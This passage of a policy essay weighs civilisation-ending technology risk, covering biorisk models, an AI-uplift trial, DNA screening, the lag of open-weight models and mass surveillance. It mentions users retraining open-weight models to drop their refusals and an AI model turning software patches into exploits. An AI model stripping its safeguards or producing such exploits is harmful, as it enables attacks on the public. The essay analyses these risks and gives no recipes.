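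Ćirković adds that the apocalyptic residual, like the richest 1 per cent, gains and loses members all the time, so he would ask what makes somebody join it. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of those who join. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional example can't show how often this happens, and Ye's main collaborator in the book is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. But if Ćirković is even partly right, an estimate of the residual that holds in a fairly free society may be too low for a repressive one.

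### Multiplying people by probabilities

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) combines the spread of a technology and people's willingness to use it in one model. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently and the first attempt always succeeds, the chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is (1 − P)^(E*y*). The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

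To estimate E, Sotos counted scientists. Between 2008 and 2015, about 1.56 million names appeared on articles about genetic techniques in PubMed, a database of medical research, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more. He accepts that far fewer people were actually engineering organisms. The count is meant to suggest how many could exploit a devastating new technique if somebody discovered one. He has no comparable source for P, so he tries out different values. His formula gives these median survival times:

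| People able to end civilisation | If P is 1 in 10 million a year | If P is 1 in a billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 years | 70,000 years |
| 180,000 | 39 years | 3,900 years |
| 1 million | 7 years | 700 years |

Sotos puts the prediction for humanity at decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. But he also calls a P of one in a billion optimistic, and with his count of 180,000 frequent authors, that value gives a prediction of nearly four thousand years. Nobody can measure human behaviour well enough to choose between the two columns.

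He also calls his results a best case for any given average P, because differences between people make survival less likely. Uncertainty about the average raises the estimated chance of survival. Suppose a million people have the technology, and P is equally likely to be 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10 billion. The chance of surviving a century is then about 50 per cent, whereas using the average of the two values would give less than 1 per cent.

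The larger difficulty is that Sotos assumes thousands of people will have the power to end civilisation, when the dispute is over whether any technology will give it to them. His model is useful for showing how little time there might be once they have it. With 10,000 capable people and the higher value of P, the risk reaches 1 per cent in about ten years. He concludes that work on defences must keep pace with any new therapy that could also serve as a weapon.

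Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper in which ten billion people each have a 1 in 10 million chance every year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before its numbers fell below 4,000. But his figures imply about 1,000 releases in the first year, so humanity would probably pass Bostrom's threshold within days. The species presumably lasts so long because a smaller population contains fewer attackers.

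A real attack can fail at many steps. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, include these steps in a model of biological risk to find out whether the greater danger comes from many actors with few resources or from a few powerful ones. They assume that the steps are independent, and that powerful actors are far rarer but more likely to succeed at each step. Under these assumptions, an attack that happens is likely to come from a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

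To see why, suppose that a state laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step of an attack and an amateur has a 30 per cent chance, and that there are 1,000 amateurs for every laboratory and all of them try. If there are ten steps, a successful attack is about 59 times as likely to come from the laboratory as from the amateurs. If there are only three steps, it is about 37 times as likely to come from the amateurs.

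A targeted safeguard can keep amateurs out by making one step very hard. An uncontainable technology would have few steps, none of which a government could make hard. As long as a biological attack takes many steps, the most likely attackers are states and well-funded organisations. Monitoring ordinary citizens would do little to stop a state.

### Whether AI is removing the steps

If AI made difficult laboratory work easy for beginners, amateurs would become much more dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with such work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use leading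 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests. Nobody told the participants which materials to use or how to operate the equipment.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

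The models were least useful when the work required exact answers. They often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences or reagents for a gene-copying task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

This is good evidence that AI had not turned beginners into competent virologists by mid-2025. It is weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because only nine people finished the core tasks and the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. A real attacker would also have to obtain the fully equipped laboratory and materials that participants were given, but a determined group could work for longer than eight weeks and share the labour.

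Anthropic added its filter against biological weapons because its own tests of its models from that period gave worrying results. Those results are compatible with the trial by Hong and colleagues, since models can outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and still give a beginner little practical help. Hong and colleagues stress this gap, but it may close. The models in their trial are now more than a year old, and a newer one that reliably gave the right sequences would remove one of the main obstacles their participants faced.

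Even a perfect AI tutor would not make existing methods uncontainable, because its users would still need DNA and equipment. But it would remove some other obstacles, so controls on those supplies would have to work better. A more serious possibility is that AI helps a skilled researcher discover a method that needs no controlled supplies. A trial in which beginners attempt known procedures cannot measure that risk.

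## How much danger do targeted safeguards remove?

A safeguard that stops nine out of ten attacks may remove nine-tenths of the danger or almost none of it, depending mainly on how many attacks would succeed without the safeguard.

### When one attack is enough

The model here is only an illustration. Suppose that a single successful attack would devastate civilisation, that attacks succeed independently of one another, and that we expect *x* successful attacks over some period (*x* can be a fraction). The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−*x*). A safeguard that stops 90 per cent of attacks divides *x* by ten:

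| Successful attacks expected without the safeguard (*x*) | Chance of devastation without it | Chance of devastation with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.1 | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 | 63 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 10 | nearly 100 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 100 | nearly 100 per cent | nearly 100 per cent |

When attacks are rare, the safeguard removes about nine-tenths of the risk. When *x* is 10, one attack still gets through on average, so devastation remains more likely than not. The safeguard would have to stop 99.9 per cent of attacks to bring that risk below 1 per cent.

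Sotos's estimates show how wide the range is. If each of his 180,000 frequent authors on genetic techniques has a one in a billion chance of ending civilisation each year, *x* is 0.018 over a century. If the chance is one in ten million, *x* is 1.8. The safeguard would cut the risk from 1.8 to 0.2 per cent in the first case and from 83 to 16 per cent in the second. Both reductions would be well worth having, but the second would still leave civilisation in serious danger.

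The same safeguard also makes the average wait for the first successful attack ten times as long, whatever the rate of attacks. If we would otherwise expect ten successful attacks a year, the wait grows from about five weeks to a year. That wouldn't save civilisation by itself, but a year might be long enough to put another defence in place.

### Why Bostrom expects so little from a halving

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk. This estimate depends on how destructive he expects the technology to be. He considers a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, and thinks the number each person could kill may be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive.

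His threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths. If no two attackers kill the same people, reaching it would take 1,200 attackers in the mildest of these five cases, and 120, 12, two and one in the others. If one person in a million is undeterrable, as he guesses, about 8,000 people would be willing to attack. Halving that number would leave 4,000, which is more than enough in every case. Even a tenfold cut, to 800, would prevent devastation only in the mildest case.

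Bostrom assumes that the number of attackers needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to R, where R is the number willing to attack. On that assumption, dividing R by *k* removes log *k* / log R of the risk. If R is 8,000, halving it removes about 8 per cent of the risk, a tenfold cut 26 per cent and a hundredfold cut 51 per cent.

So stopping nine attackers in ten removes 90 per cent of the risk in the top row of the table but only 26 per cent here, because the assumed number of successes differs. Bostrom considers a world where the technology is already easy and everybody who wants to use it can, so most cuts leave more attackers than devastation requires. In the top row, even one success is unlikely. If each of the 8,000 willing people had only a one-in-a-million chance of getting the means and succeeding within a decade, we would expect 0.008 successes. Halving the number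 of willing people would then halve the risk, even if one success could kill everyone.

Most targeted safeguards lower the chance that an attempt succeeds by making the materials or knowledge harder to get. They can therefore remove a large share of the danger while a technology is difficult to use, but very little once the ingredients are common household items.

If we don't know which situation we are in, we can average over both. Suppose *x* is equally likely to fall in any of the six orders of magnitude from 0.001 to 1,000, and one success is enough for devastation. The average risk is 54 per cent without the safeguard and 38 per cent with it, so the safeguard removes about three-tenths of the total. The range is arbitrary, but the source of the remaining risk is informative. About 32 of the remaining 38 percentage points come from cases where *x* is above ten. Adding more safeguards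 of similar strength would reduce that part of the risk only slowly, so reformers have the better argument there.

### What biologists and forecasters expect

Experts' estimates for biology suggest that *x* is small there. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 of the best general forecasters, about the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The survey, from 2025, also asked how the chance would change if large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, reached certain levels of ability. The median expert gave these answers:

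| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3 per cent |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5 per cent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25 per cent |
| The same help to non-experts, but with two safeguards in force | 0.4 per cent |

One of the two safeguards would require AI companies to protect their models against jailbreaks and keep the models' weights private. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anybody who has them can run a copy of the model. The other safeguard is laws in the major economies that require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

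Together the safeguards remove about two-thirds of the risk in the influenza scenario, including nearly nine-tenths of the part that AI added. If the annual risk stayed constant for 20 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 22 per cent without the safeguards and 8 per cent with them. These are good results for measures that would leave most people's lives unchanged.

The experts are still only giving opinions about an event with almost no track record, and one much smaller than Bostrom fears. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would have to be about 12,000 times deadlier to reach his threshold. They may have expected the safeguards to stop a careless amateur more often than a well-funded group capable of something far worse.

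The experts also badly underestimated AI progress. Most thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030, but tests by the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the median expert was right about how much that ability raises the risk, the risk for 2028 was already closer to 1.5 per cent than to 0.3 per cent.

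Later evidence moved the estimates slightly the other way. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked forecasters to predict the results of the mid-2025 laboratory trial in which AI gave beginners little measurable help. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of them lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the outcome. They thought that a future trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful would imply only a doubling of the chance of an outbreak. Evidently they expected other obstacles to stop many of the people AI had helped. The general forecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than the specialists did, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on the expert medians.

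The 0.4 per cent figure also assumes safeguards that didn't exist in 2026. DNA screening was still largely voluntary, and anybody could download the weights of some very capable models.

### Who has to screen DNA

The United States has relied on voluntary screening, but according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, executive orders from both President Biden and President Trump made federal funding conditional on buying only from companies that screen. This gives suppliers that want to sell to universities a reason to screen, but it doesn't bind suppliers whose customers have no federal money.

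A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would go further by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require every gene synthesis company to screen its orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill would also create a place to test screening tools, so officials could update the rules as biology changed. California legislators proposed similar duties for their state.

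Much of the industry wants a law requiring screening. Gammack, who heads a company that already screens, calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. His company sometimes delays an order or turns a customer away, and the sale may then go to a competitor that doesn't screen. He has a commercial interest in making competitors bear the same cost, but that doesn't make him wrong about the incentive. Scientists and AI developers with very different views on AI policy made the same request in an open letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, and would extend the duty to the sale of synthesis equipment.

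Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees unusual support for such a law in both American parties. The obstacles are deadlock in Congress and the risk that regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules. Hopkins also describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, includes new biosecurity safeguards, but according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*, it had not reached full negotiations between the EU's institutions by mid-2026.

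The technical standard was changing too. The American framework had told companies to look for DNA that resembles a listed danger. From 13 October 2026, they were due to look for DNA whose function is dangerous, whether or not it resembles anything on a list. This would be better at catching designs that nature never produced, which AI is making easier to create. But predicting what an unfamiliar sequence will do is far harder than comparing two sequences. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* on 2 October that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised before the deadline.

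It is hard to say how much of the market already screens. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that members of the industry's voluntary group supplied 80 per cent of the world market. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that roughly 80 per cent of *providers* would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. These are different quantities. If four large companies made 80 per cent of sales and sixteen small ones made the rest, and only the large ones screened, only a fifth of providers would be screening.

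According to the Institute for Progress, published tests have found that a determined buyer can still obtain hazardous sequences under the voluntary system. That is a serious weakness, but screening may still help, because many would-be attackers are less competent than the specialists who run such tests, and some wouldn't place an order if they thought somebody might check it.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

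Attackers who do place an order and are refused may try something else. Displacement is the shift of attackers from a protected target or method to an unprotected one. For instance, checking airport passengers for guns may protect aeroplanes but lead attackers to target a railway station instead.

A small extension of the model shows when this matters. Let *b* be the share of attacks that a safeguard stops, *d* the share of stopped attackers who try another method, and *s* the second method's chance of success as a fraction of the first's. The share of successful attacks prevented is then *b*(1 − *ds*). If the safeguard stops 90 per cent of attacks and half the stopped attackers switch to a method that works equally well, it prevents only 45 per cent of successful attacks. If the second method works only a fifth as often, the safeguard prevents 81 per cent.

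Someone who can't get a virus may build a bomb instead and kill dozens of people. A police force would rightly count that as a failure, but civilisation would survive. So displacement matters for Bostrom's hypothesis only if the person turns to another means of mass destruction, and few people have access to even one.

Displacement within the same method is more worrying. A buyer who switches from a company that screens orders to one that doesn't may lose only a little time, and the virus would be just as deadly. Safeguards of this kind therefore need wide coverage.

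The Institute for Progress nevertheless thinks that partial coverage can work well, provided attackers can't tell which companies screen. If 80 per cent of companies screen reliably, a buyer picks companies at random, and each refusal has a one-in-four chance of leading to arrest, the buyer has an even chance of being supplied before being caught. At 95 per cent coverage the chance falls to about 17 per cent, and at 50 per cent it rises to 80 per cent. An attacker who feared those odds might not try.

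The argument depends heavily on buyers not knowing which companies screen and on somebody following up refusals. Companies that screen often say so, as Gammack does, so buyers can partly work out which ones to avoid. A company that declines a suspicious order without telling anyone protects itself but leaves the buyer free to try again. Mandatory screening would reduce both problems in the countries that adopted it. Hopkins expects American rules to affect companies abroad too, because they would have to comply to sell to American customers.

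### A head start of a few months

With AI, attackers have an even easier way round a safeguard. A company such as Anthropic can filter what its own models tell people, because users reach those models through its servers. It has no such control over an *open-weight* model, which anybody can download and run. Once the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy, and users can retrain the model to answer requests it originally refused.

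Restrictions on closed models alone therefore protect people only until an open-weight model reaches the same level. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimated this delay by comparing open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap between the two dates was four months, or six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

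Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers have tuned them more aggressively for the public ones. Closed laboratories also sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction also applies to the four-month figure, the lag would be nearly eight months.

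Estimates for computer hacking fall in the same range. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested was four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from the six to ten months it had measured earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in this field at six to seven months. The lag in biology may differ, but if it is close to these figures, filters on closed models give a head start of well under a year. A head start of four to eight months would cover 3 to 7 per cent of a decade.

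This affects the expert survey because its most hopeful estimate assumed closed weights. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 147 scored by o3, the model that had matched the virologists. The index measures general ability, so Kimi K2.5 might still be worse at virology. But governments can no longer count on company filters to cover every model with roughly o3's general ability.

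After the weights are public, an amateur would still have to buy or rent expensive hardware to run the largest models, and a firm that rents it out could refuse suspicious customers. These obstacles extend the head start only a little. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from no more than a year earlier.

Governments could try to restrict open-weight models too. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Restricting open models would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions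 more. A critic in the same article considers that overstated because criminals can change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Recent evidence supports the critic's point. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000.

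In biology, a head start of a few months would be useful if governments spent it tightening control of DNA and laboratory equipment, but legislatures seldom move that fast. In August 2026, more than six months after Cotton introduced his bill, Hopkins still listed deadlock in Congress as one of the obstacles to a screening law. If a government waited for a dangerous closed model to appear before it began to legislate, it would probably still be debating when the open version came out.

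## Would preventive policing work, and what would it endanger?

If a technology is so easy to use that strong safeguards still let many attacks through, Bostrom proposes watching everybody closely enough to stop attackers before they act. The system would have to find almost all of a tiny number of would-be attackers among billions of people, without leading to a tyranny as bad as the attacks.

### Finding 8,000 people among eight billion

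Bostrom guesses that one person in a million is undeterrable, which would mean about 8,000 people worldwide. A system that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would miss eight. If all 8,000 tried and one success were enough to devastate civilisation, the chance of stopping them all would be 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, the system could miss no more than roughly one attacker in 800,000.

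One success might not be enough, however. In the five cases that Bostrom considers, from a million deaths per attacker to everyone alive, devastation would take 1,200, 120, 12, two or one successful attackers. The table treats these cases as equally likely, and assumes that all 8,000 people try once and that the system misses each of them independently:

| Share of attackers stopped | Attackers missed, on average | Chance that nobody gets through | Chance of devastation, averaged over the five cases |
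|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | practically nil | 100 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 800 | practically nil | 80 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 80 | practically nil | 60 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 8 | 0.03 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.8 | 45 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 99.999 per cent | 0.08 | 92 per cent | 2 per cent |

Surveillance would solve the problem only if it were far more reliable than any police force has ever been. A force that prevented 99 per cent of murders would be the best in history, but the same success rate against attacks that could devastate civilisation would still leave devastation more likely than not.

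The required reliability also depends on Bostrom's guess about the number of attackers. If only one person in a hundred million were willing to attack, there would be 80 attackers, and a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of attackers would have a 92 per cent chance of stopping all 80.

The assumption of independent misses favours the system, because technical failures tend to affect many people at once. A network that works 99.9 per cent of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year, and anyone ready to attack during those hours gets through. An attacker who can predict or cause a failure can time the attack to coincide with it.

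Gaps in coverage would do even more damage. If a tenth of humanity lived in countries that refused to take part, about 800 of the 8,000 would be unwatched. Even with perfect surveillance everywhere else, the risk would be 80 per cent, the same as under a worldwide system that stopped nine attackers in ten.

### Innocent suspects

A system can catch more attackers by treating more people as suspects. Bostrom expects that, after losing several cities, the public would accept a hundred innocent prisoners for every plotter. At that ratio, catching all 8,000 plotters could mean locking up 800,000 innocent people, or one person in every 10,000. He also mentions a policy of imprisoning anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Among people just above that threshold, there would be about 99 innocent people for each plotter.

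Even this harsh policy would need very strong evidence. Before investigators know anything about a person, the chance that they are a plotter is one in a million. To raise it to one in a hundred, investigators need a sign that is about 10,000 times as common among plotters as among everyone else. If every plotter showed the sign, no more than one innocent person in 10,000 could show it too. Violent opinions would hardly qualify, because too many harmless people express them. In the "easy nukes" scenario, handling glass, metal and a battery wouldn't qualify, because electricians do it every day.

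Bostrom's "freedom tag", a camera that everyone would wear, would record what people do, so the software could look for a whole sequence of preparations instead of guessing from somebody's character. Most false alarms would end in a brief conversation with an officer, which is a much smaller wrong than imprisonment, so far more of them would be acceptable.

But officers would have to deal with the alarms. If each of eight billion tags raised one false alarm a year, and each alarm took an officer ten minutes, the work would require about 740,000 full-time officers. At one false alarm a month, it would require nearly nine million. By Bostrom's estimate, a workforce that size would include about nine members of the apocalyptic residual, the people the system is supposed to stop, unless vetting kept them out.

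At Bostrom's illustrative price of $140 a person, monitoring today's 8.3 billion people would still cost just under 1 per cent of world GDP, which is now about $120 trillion. Paying nine million officers an average of $20,000 would use up $22 of each person's $140.

The remainder may not be enough to pay for the monitoring. Suppose an AI model costs 10 cents per million tokens, the small units in which such models process text and images, and that one picture takes 1,000 tokens. The whole $140 would then buy one picture about every 22 seconds, with no money left for sound, the tag or the officers. The system could miss a lot between pictures. If the price of computing fell tenfold, the interval would drop to about two seconds, so Bostrom may well be right that cost will not be an obstacle for long.

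A worldwide average also does not show who would have to pay. In a country with an average income of $700 a year, $140 is a fifth of that income. Richer countries would probably have to pay for surveillance in poorer ones, because any country without it would endanger the others.

### What the phone records revealed

No government has built anything like Bostrom's system, so the evidence comes from much narrower programmes. The best documented is the National Security Agency's bulk collection of American telephone records, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in June 2013. The NSA collected the numbers, time and length of nearly every call that certain companies handled, but not what people said. Analysts started from a number they had reason to link to terrorism, then looked at its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If every phone had 100 contacts and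 none overlapped, those three steps would lead from one phone to about a million others.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency, examined the programme with access to classified material. Medine (2014), its chairman, reported the findings to Congress in *Statement of David Medine*. The Board judged that the programme had "only minimal value" against terrorism. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

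The records did give investigators extra leads on people they already suspected, and helped to show that some foreign plots had no connection with the United States. But the Board thought the leads mostly duplicated the FBI's own work. It also doubted that Americans should give up all their phone records to help in cases where their country was not under threat. Two of the five members disagreed with parts of this analysis.

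New America, a research organisation, reached a similar conclusion from public records. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* examined 225 people with links to al-Qaeda or sympathy for it whom the United States had charged with terrorism since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NSA's phone records played an identifiable part in starting at most 1.8 per cent of the cases, or about four. NSA surveillance of foreigners abroad played a role in 4.4 per cent, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified legal authority in 1.3 per cent. Most investigations began with informants, tips from local communities or targeted intelligence work.

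These figures contrast sharply with officials' claims. After Snowden's disclosures, President Obama said that information from the NSA's programmes had averted at least 50 threats. The government's main example for the phone records was a San Diego cab driver who had sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. Officials defended the database as a way to act quickly, but New America found that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before tapping his phone.

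Lawfare, a website on national security law, called the study "fatally flawed", and it does have gaps. In 62 of the 225 cases, public records don't reveal how the investigation began. If NSA surveillance had started all of them, it would account for about 35 per cent of the cases instead of 7.5 per cent. The study would also miss any plot that the authorities stopped without charging anyone in the United States. But the Oversight Board, which could see classified material, judged the phone records no more favourably.

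A later version of the programme did little better. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) describes the Board's finding that the programme led to only one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. Of 15 intelligence reports that used the call records, only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 because of problems complying with the programme's rules.

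This is poor evidence about how well a freedom tag would work. Phone records show who contacts whom, so they are most useful against organised groups. Someone who builds a weapon alone and calls nobody leaves no trace in them, but a camera around that person's neck might record the whole process. Serious plots in the United States were also rare while the programmes ran, so even an excellent system would have had few to detect.

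The findings are better evidence about the people who run surveillance. Officials who believed in a programme greatly overstated what it had achieved, and outsiders could correct them only after a leak. New America also argues that American counterterrorism was weak mainly because agencies failed to understand and share information they already had. For instance, agencies knew before the 11 September attacks that two of the hijackers were in the country. Collecting more data would not have solved that problem, although AI that could read everything an agency holds might help.

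The commission that investigated those attacks proposed that the government should have to show that a power "actually materially enhances security" before keeping it. The power to collect phone records did not meet that standard. Nobody could apply it to a system against black balls before one appeared, because there would be no attacks to stop. Supporters would have to rely on tests and simulations, and the public would have to trust the people who ran them.

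### Rules that limit what officials see

Bostrom's main protection against abuse is structured transparency, which would require several independent parties to consent to any use of the system. A simple version would encrypt all the recordings and divide the key among five institutions, all of which would have to agree to decrypt them. If each institution had an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control, the chance of all five doing so would be 1 in 100,000.

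The same rule could make the system useless in an emergency. If each institution had a 2 per cent chance of being unreachable, there would be nearly a 10 per cent chance that nobody could unlock the recordings in time. Allowing any three of the five to unlock them would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 10,000, but raise the chance of capture to almost 1 per cent. These figures assume that the institutions are independent; if one president appointed the heads of all five, a single bad election could lead to the capture of them all.

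The NSA's phone programme was an early attempt at something similar. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. A special court renewed the programme about every 90 days. Medine reports that the Board found no significant intentional misuse and no bad faith, which is encouraging. The violations it found came from the programme's size and technical complexity.

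But the Board also concluded that the law the government relied on did not authorise the programme. The court had approved it repeatedly since 2006, but it heard only from the government's lawyers and didn't publish an opinion explaining its reasoning until after the leak. The limits on searches also weakened in 2012, when a computer began automatically putting everything within three steps of every approved number into a separate store. The Board had to ask for a rule requiring suspicion before analysts could search that store.

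The Board's remedies suggest how a better design might work. It wanted outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, more opportunities for appeal, and publication of the court's major decisions as far as security allowed. It also recommended going two steps from a suspect instead of three, which would cut the number of phones from about a million to about 10,000 in the example with 100 contacts per phone. Bostrom's cryptography could enforce such a limit more reliably than a written rule, but somebody would still have to choose the limit.

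The phone programme's record supports Bostrom's claim that a system could be "somewhat resistant" to misuse. Its safeguards seem to have prevented officials from spying on personal enemies, but they didn't prevent the government from collecting far more than the law allowed.

### Speech, trust and warnings

Surveillance can change people's behaviour even if nobody abuses it. The Board expected the phone programme to have a chilling effect: people would avoid lawful activities because the government might learn of them. Journalists' sources and members of controversial groups would have most reason to be careful. The Board did not measure this effect, but phone records reveal much less than a microphone that is always on. Bostrom himself worries that people who believe everything is on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional".

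This could make civilisation less safe as well as less free. He recommends better systems for whistleblowers as one of his targeted measures, but a scientist may hesitate to report a reckless government laboratory if the same government can listen to the call. Police may also get fewer tips from people who feel that the state treats them as suspects, and New America found that tips from local communities were among the methods that started most terrorism investigations. A near-perfect system could do without such help, but a mediocre one might lose more information than it gained.

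### A tyranny that nobody could overthrow

The gravest danger is that a government would use the system to stay in power for ever. Bostrom accepts that better social control could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People with unpopular beliefs could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous.

In *Into the darkness?*, the political philosopher Bertram (2026) describes how AI might make resistance impossible. People who oppose a government have to find one another, argue and make plans. If AI analysed all of that in real time, the police could arrest them before they acted. Even hiding a persecuted family might fail, because the extra people would change the building's energy readings. Bertram offers little evidence for this fear, and he admits that some institutions still constrain would-be tyrants and that rulers eventually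 die.

Surveillance could be disastrous even if it didn't make tyranny more likely to begin, because it could make it harder for people to remove a tyrannical government. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a free government has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of turning into a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 2 per cent chance each year of falling. In the long run, the country would spend 20 per cent of its time under tyranny. If surveillance cut the chance of falling to 0.1 per cent and changed nothing else, that share would rise to 83 per cent.

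Such a government might even cause the devastation that the system was meant to prevent. In a note, Bostrom imagines leaders who would kill a very large part of their own population to keep power or gain resources. At present that would usually provoke revolts and ruin the economy, but an AI police force could suppress the revolts and robots could replace the workers. He finds some reassurance in the fact that the same technology would reduce the motive. A ruler with an invincible police force wouldn't need to kill people to stay in power, and an automated economy could give everyone a high standard of living at little cost. This reassurance assumes that the ruler is self-interested. Leaders who kill for ideological reasons might do so even if they could easily support everyone.

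Companies might act as a check on governments by refusing to supply technology that governments need. In 2026 Anthropic refused to remove limits on using its AI models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the US Department of War declared the company a supply chain risk. The designation threatened to bar other firms from using Anthropic's models in their work for the department. The department had a reasonable case for buying its AI elsewhere, since armed forces can't depend on a supplier that might cut them off during a war. But punishing the company went much further than declining to buy from it.

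The dispute suggests that a company's refusal is a weak defence against surveillance. A government can pressure the company, turn to a less scrupulous competitor or wait for an open-weight model that anyone can run. The wait might be short, since open-weight models have recently been less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

Much of this danger exists without freedom tags. Bertram worries about the data that phones, shops and household devices already produce, and Bostrom thinks society might drift into near-total surveillance for the sake of convenience. If so, the tag would add less to the risk of tyranny than it seems to. But it would remove whatever privacy people still had when they left their phones at home.

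The US government began collecting phone records in bulk after an attack, the public found out, and the NSA eventually stopped a later version of the programme. This gives some hope, because it shows that surveillance can be reversed, at least in a democracy with a free press and when the programme has achieved very little. A system that had nearly eliminated crime would have many more defenders.

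### Attackers created by surveillance

If repression creates attackers, as Ćirković argues, surveillance could slowly produce totalitarian conditions and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual, which would give governments a reason for still more surveillance. He gives no figures for the size of the effect.

If surveillance stops 99.9 per cent of attackers but doubles the number of people who want to attack, it misses 16 people instead of eight. That is still far fewer than the 8,000 attackers there would be without surveillance. To do more harm than good in this respect, the system would have to multiply the number of attackers by more than a thousand. A system that stopped only half of them would do net harm if it more than doubled their number.

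Ćirković's argument is therefore strongest against weak surveillance and against a system that a government is still building. People might resent the cameras long before the cameras could reliably stop anyone. The argument would also apply to a government that left some areas unwatched, since people radicalised elsewhere could travel there.

As a remedy, he proposes limiting totalitarian movements and persuading people out of extremism. He thinks persuasion may be easier with people radicalised by repression, because their original opposition to it suggests a sound moral sense. This is speculative, as he recognises when he calls for further research. Even if the remedy worked, it might do little more than delay the danger.

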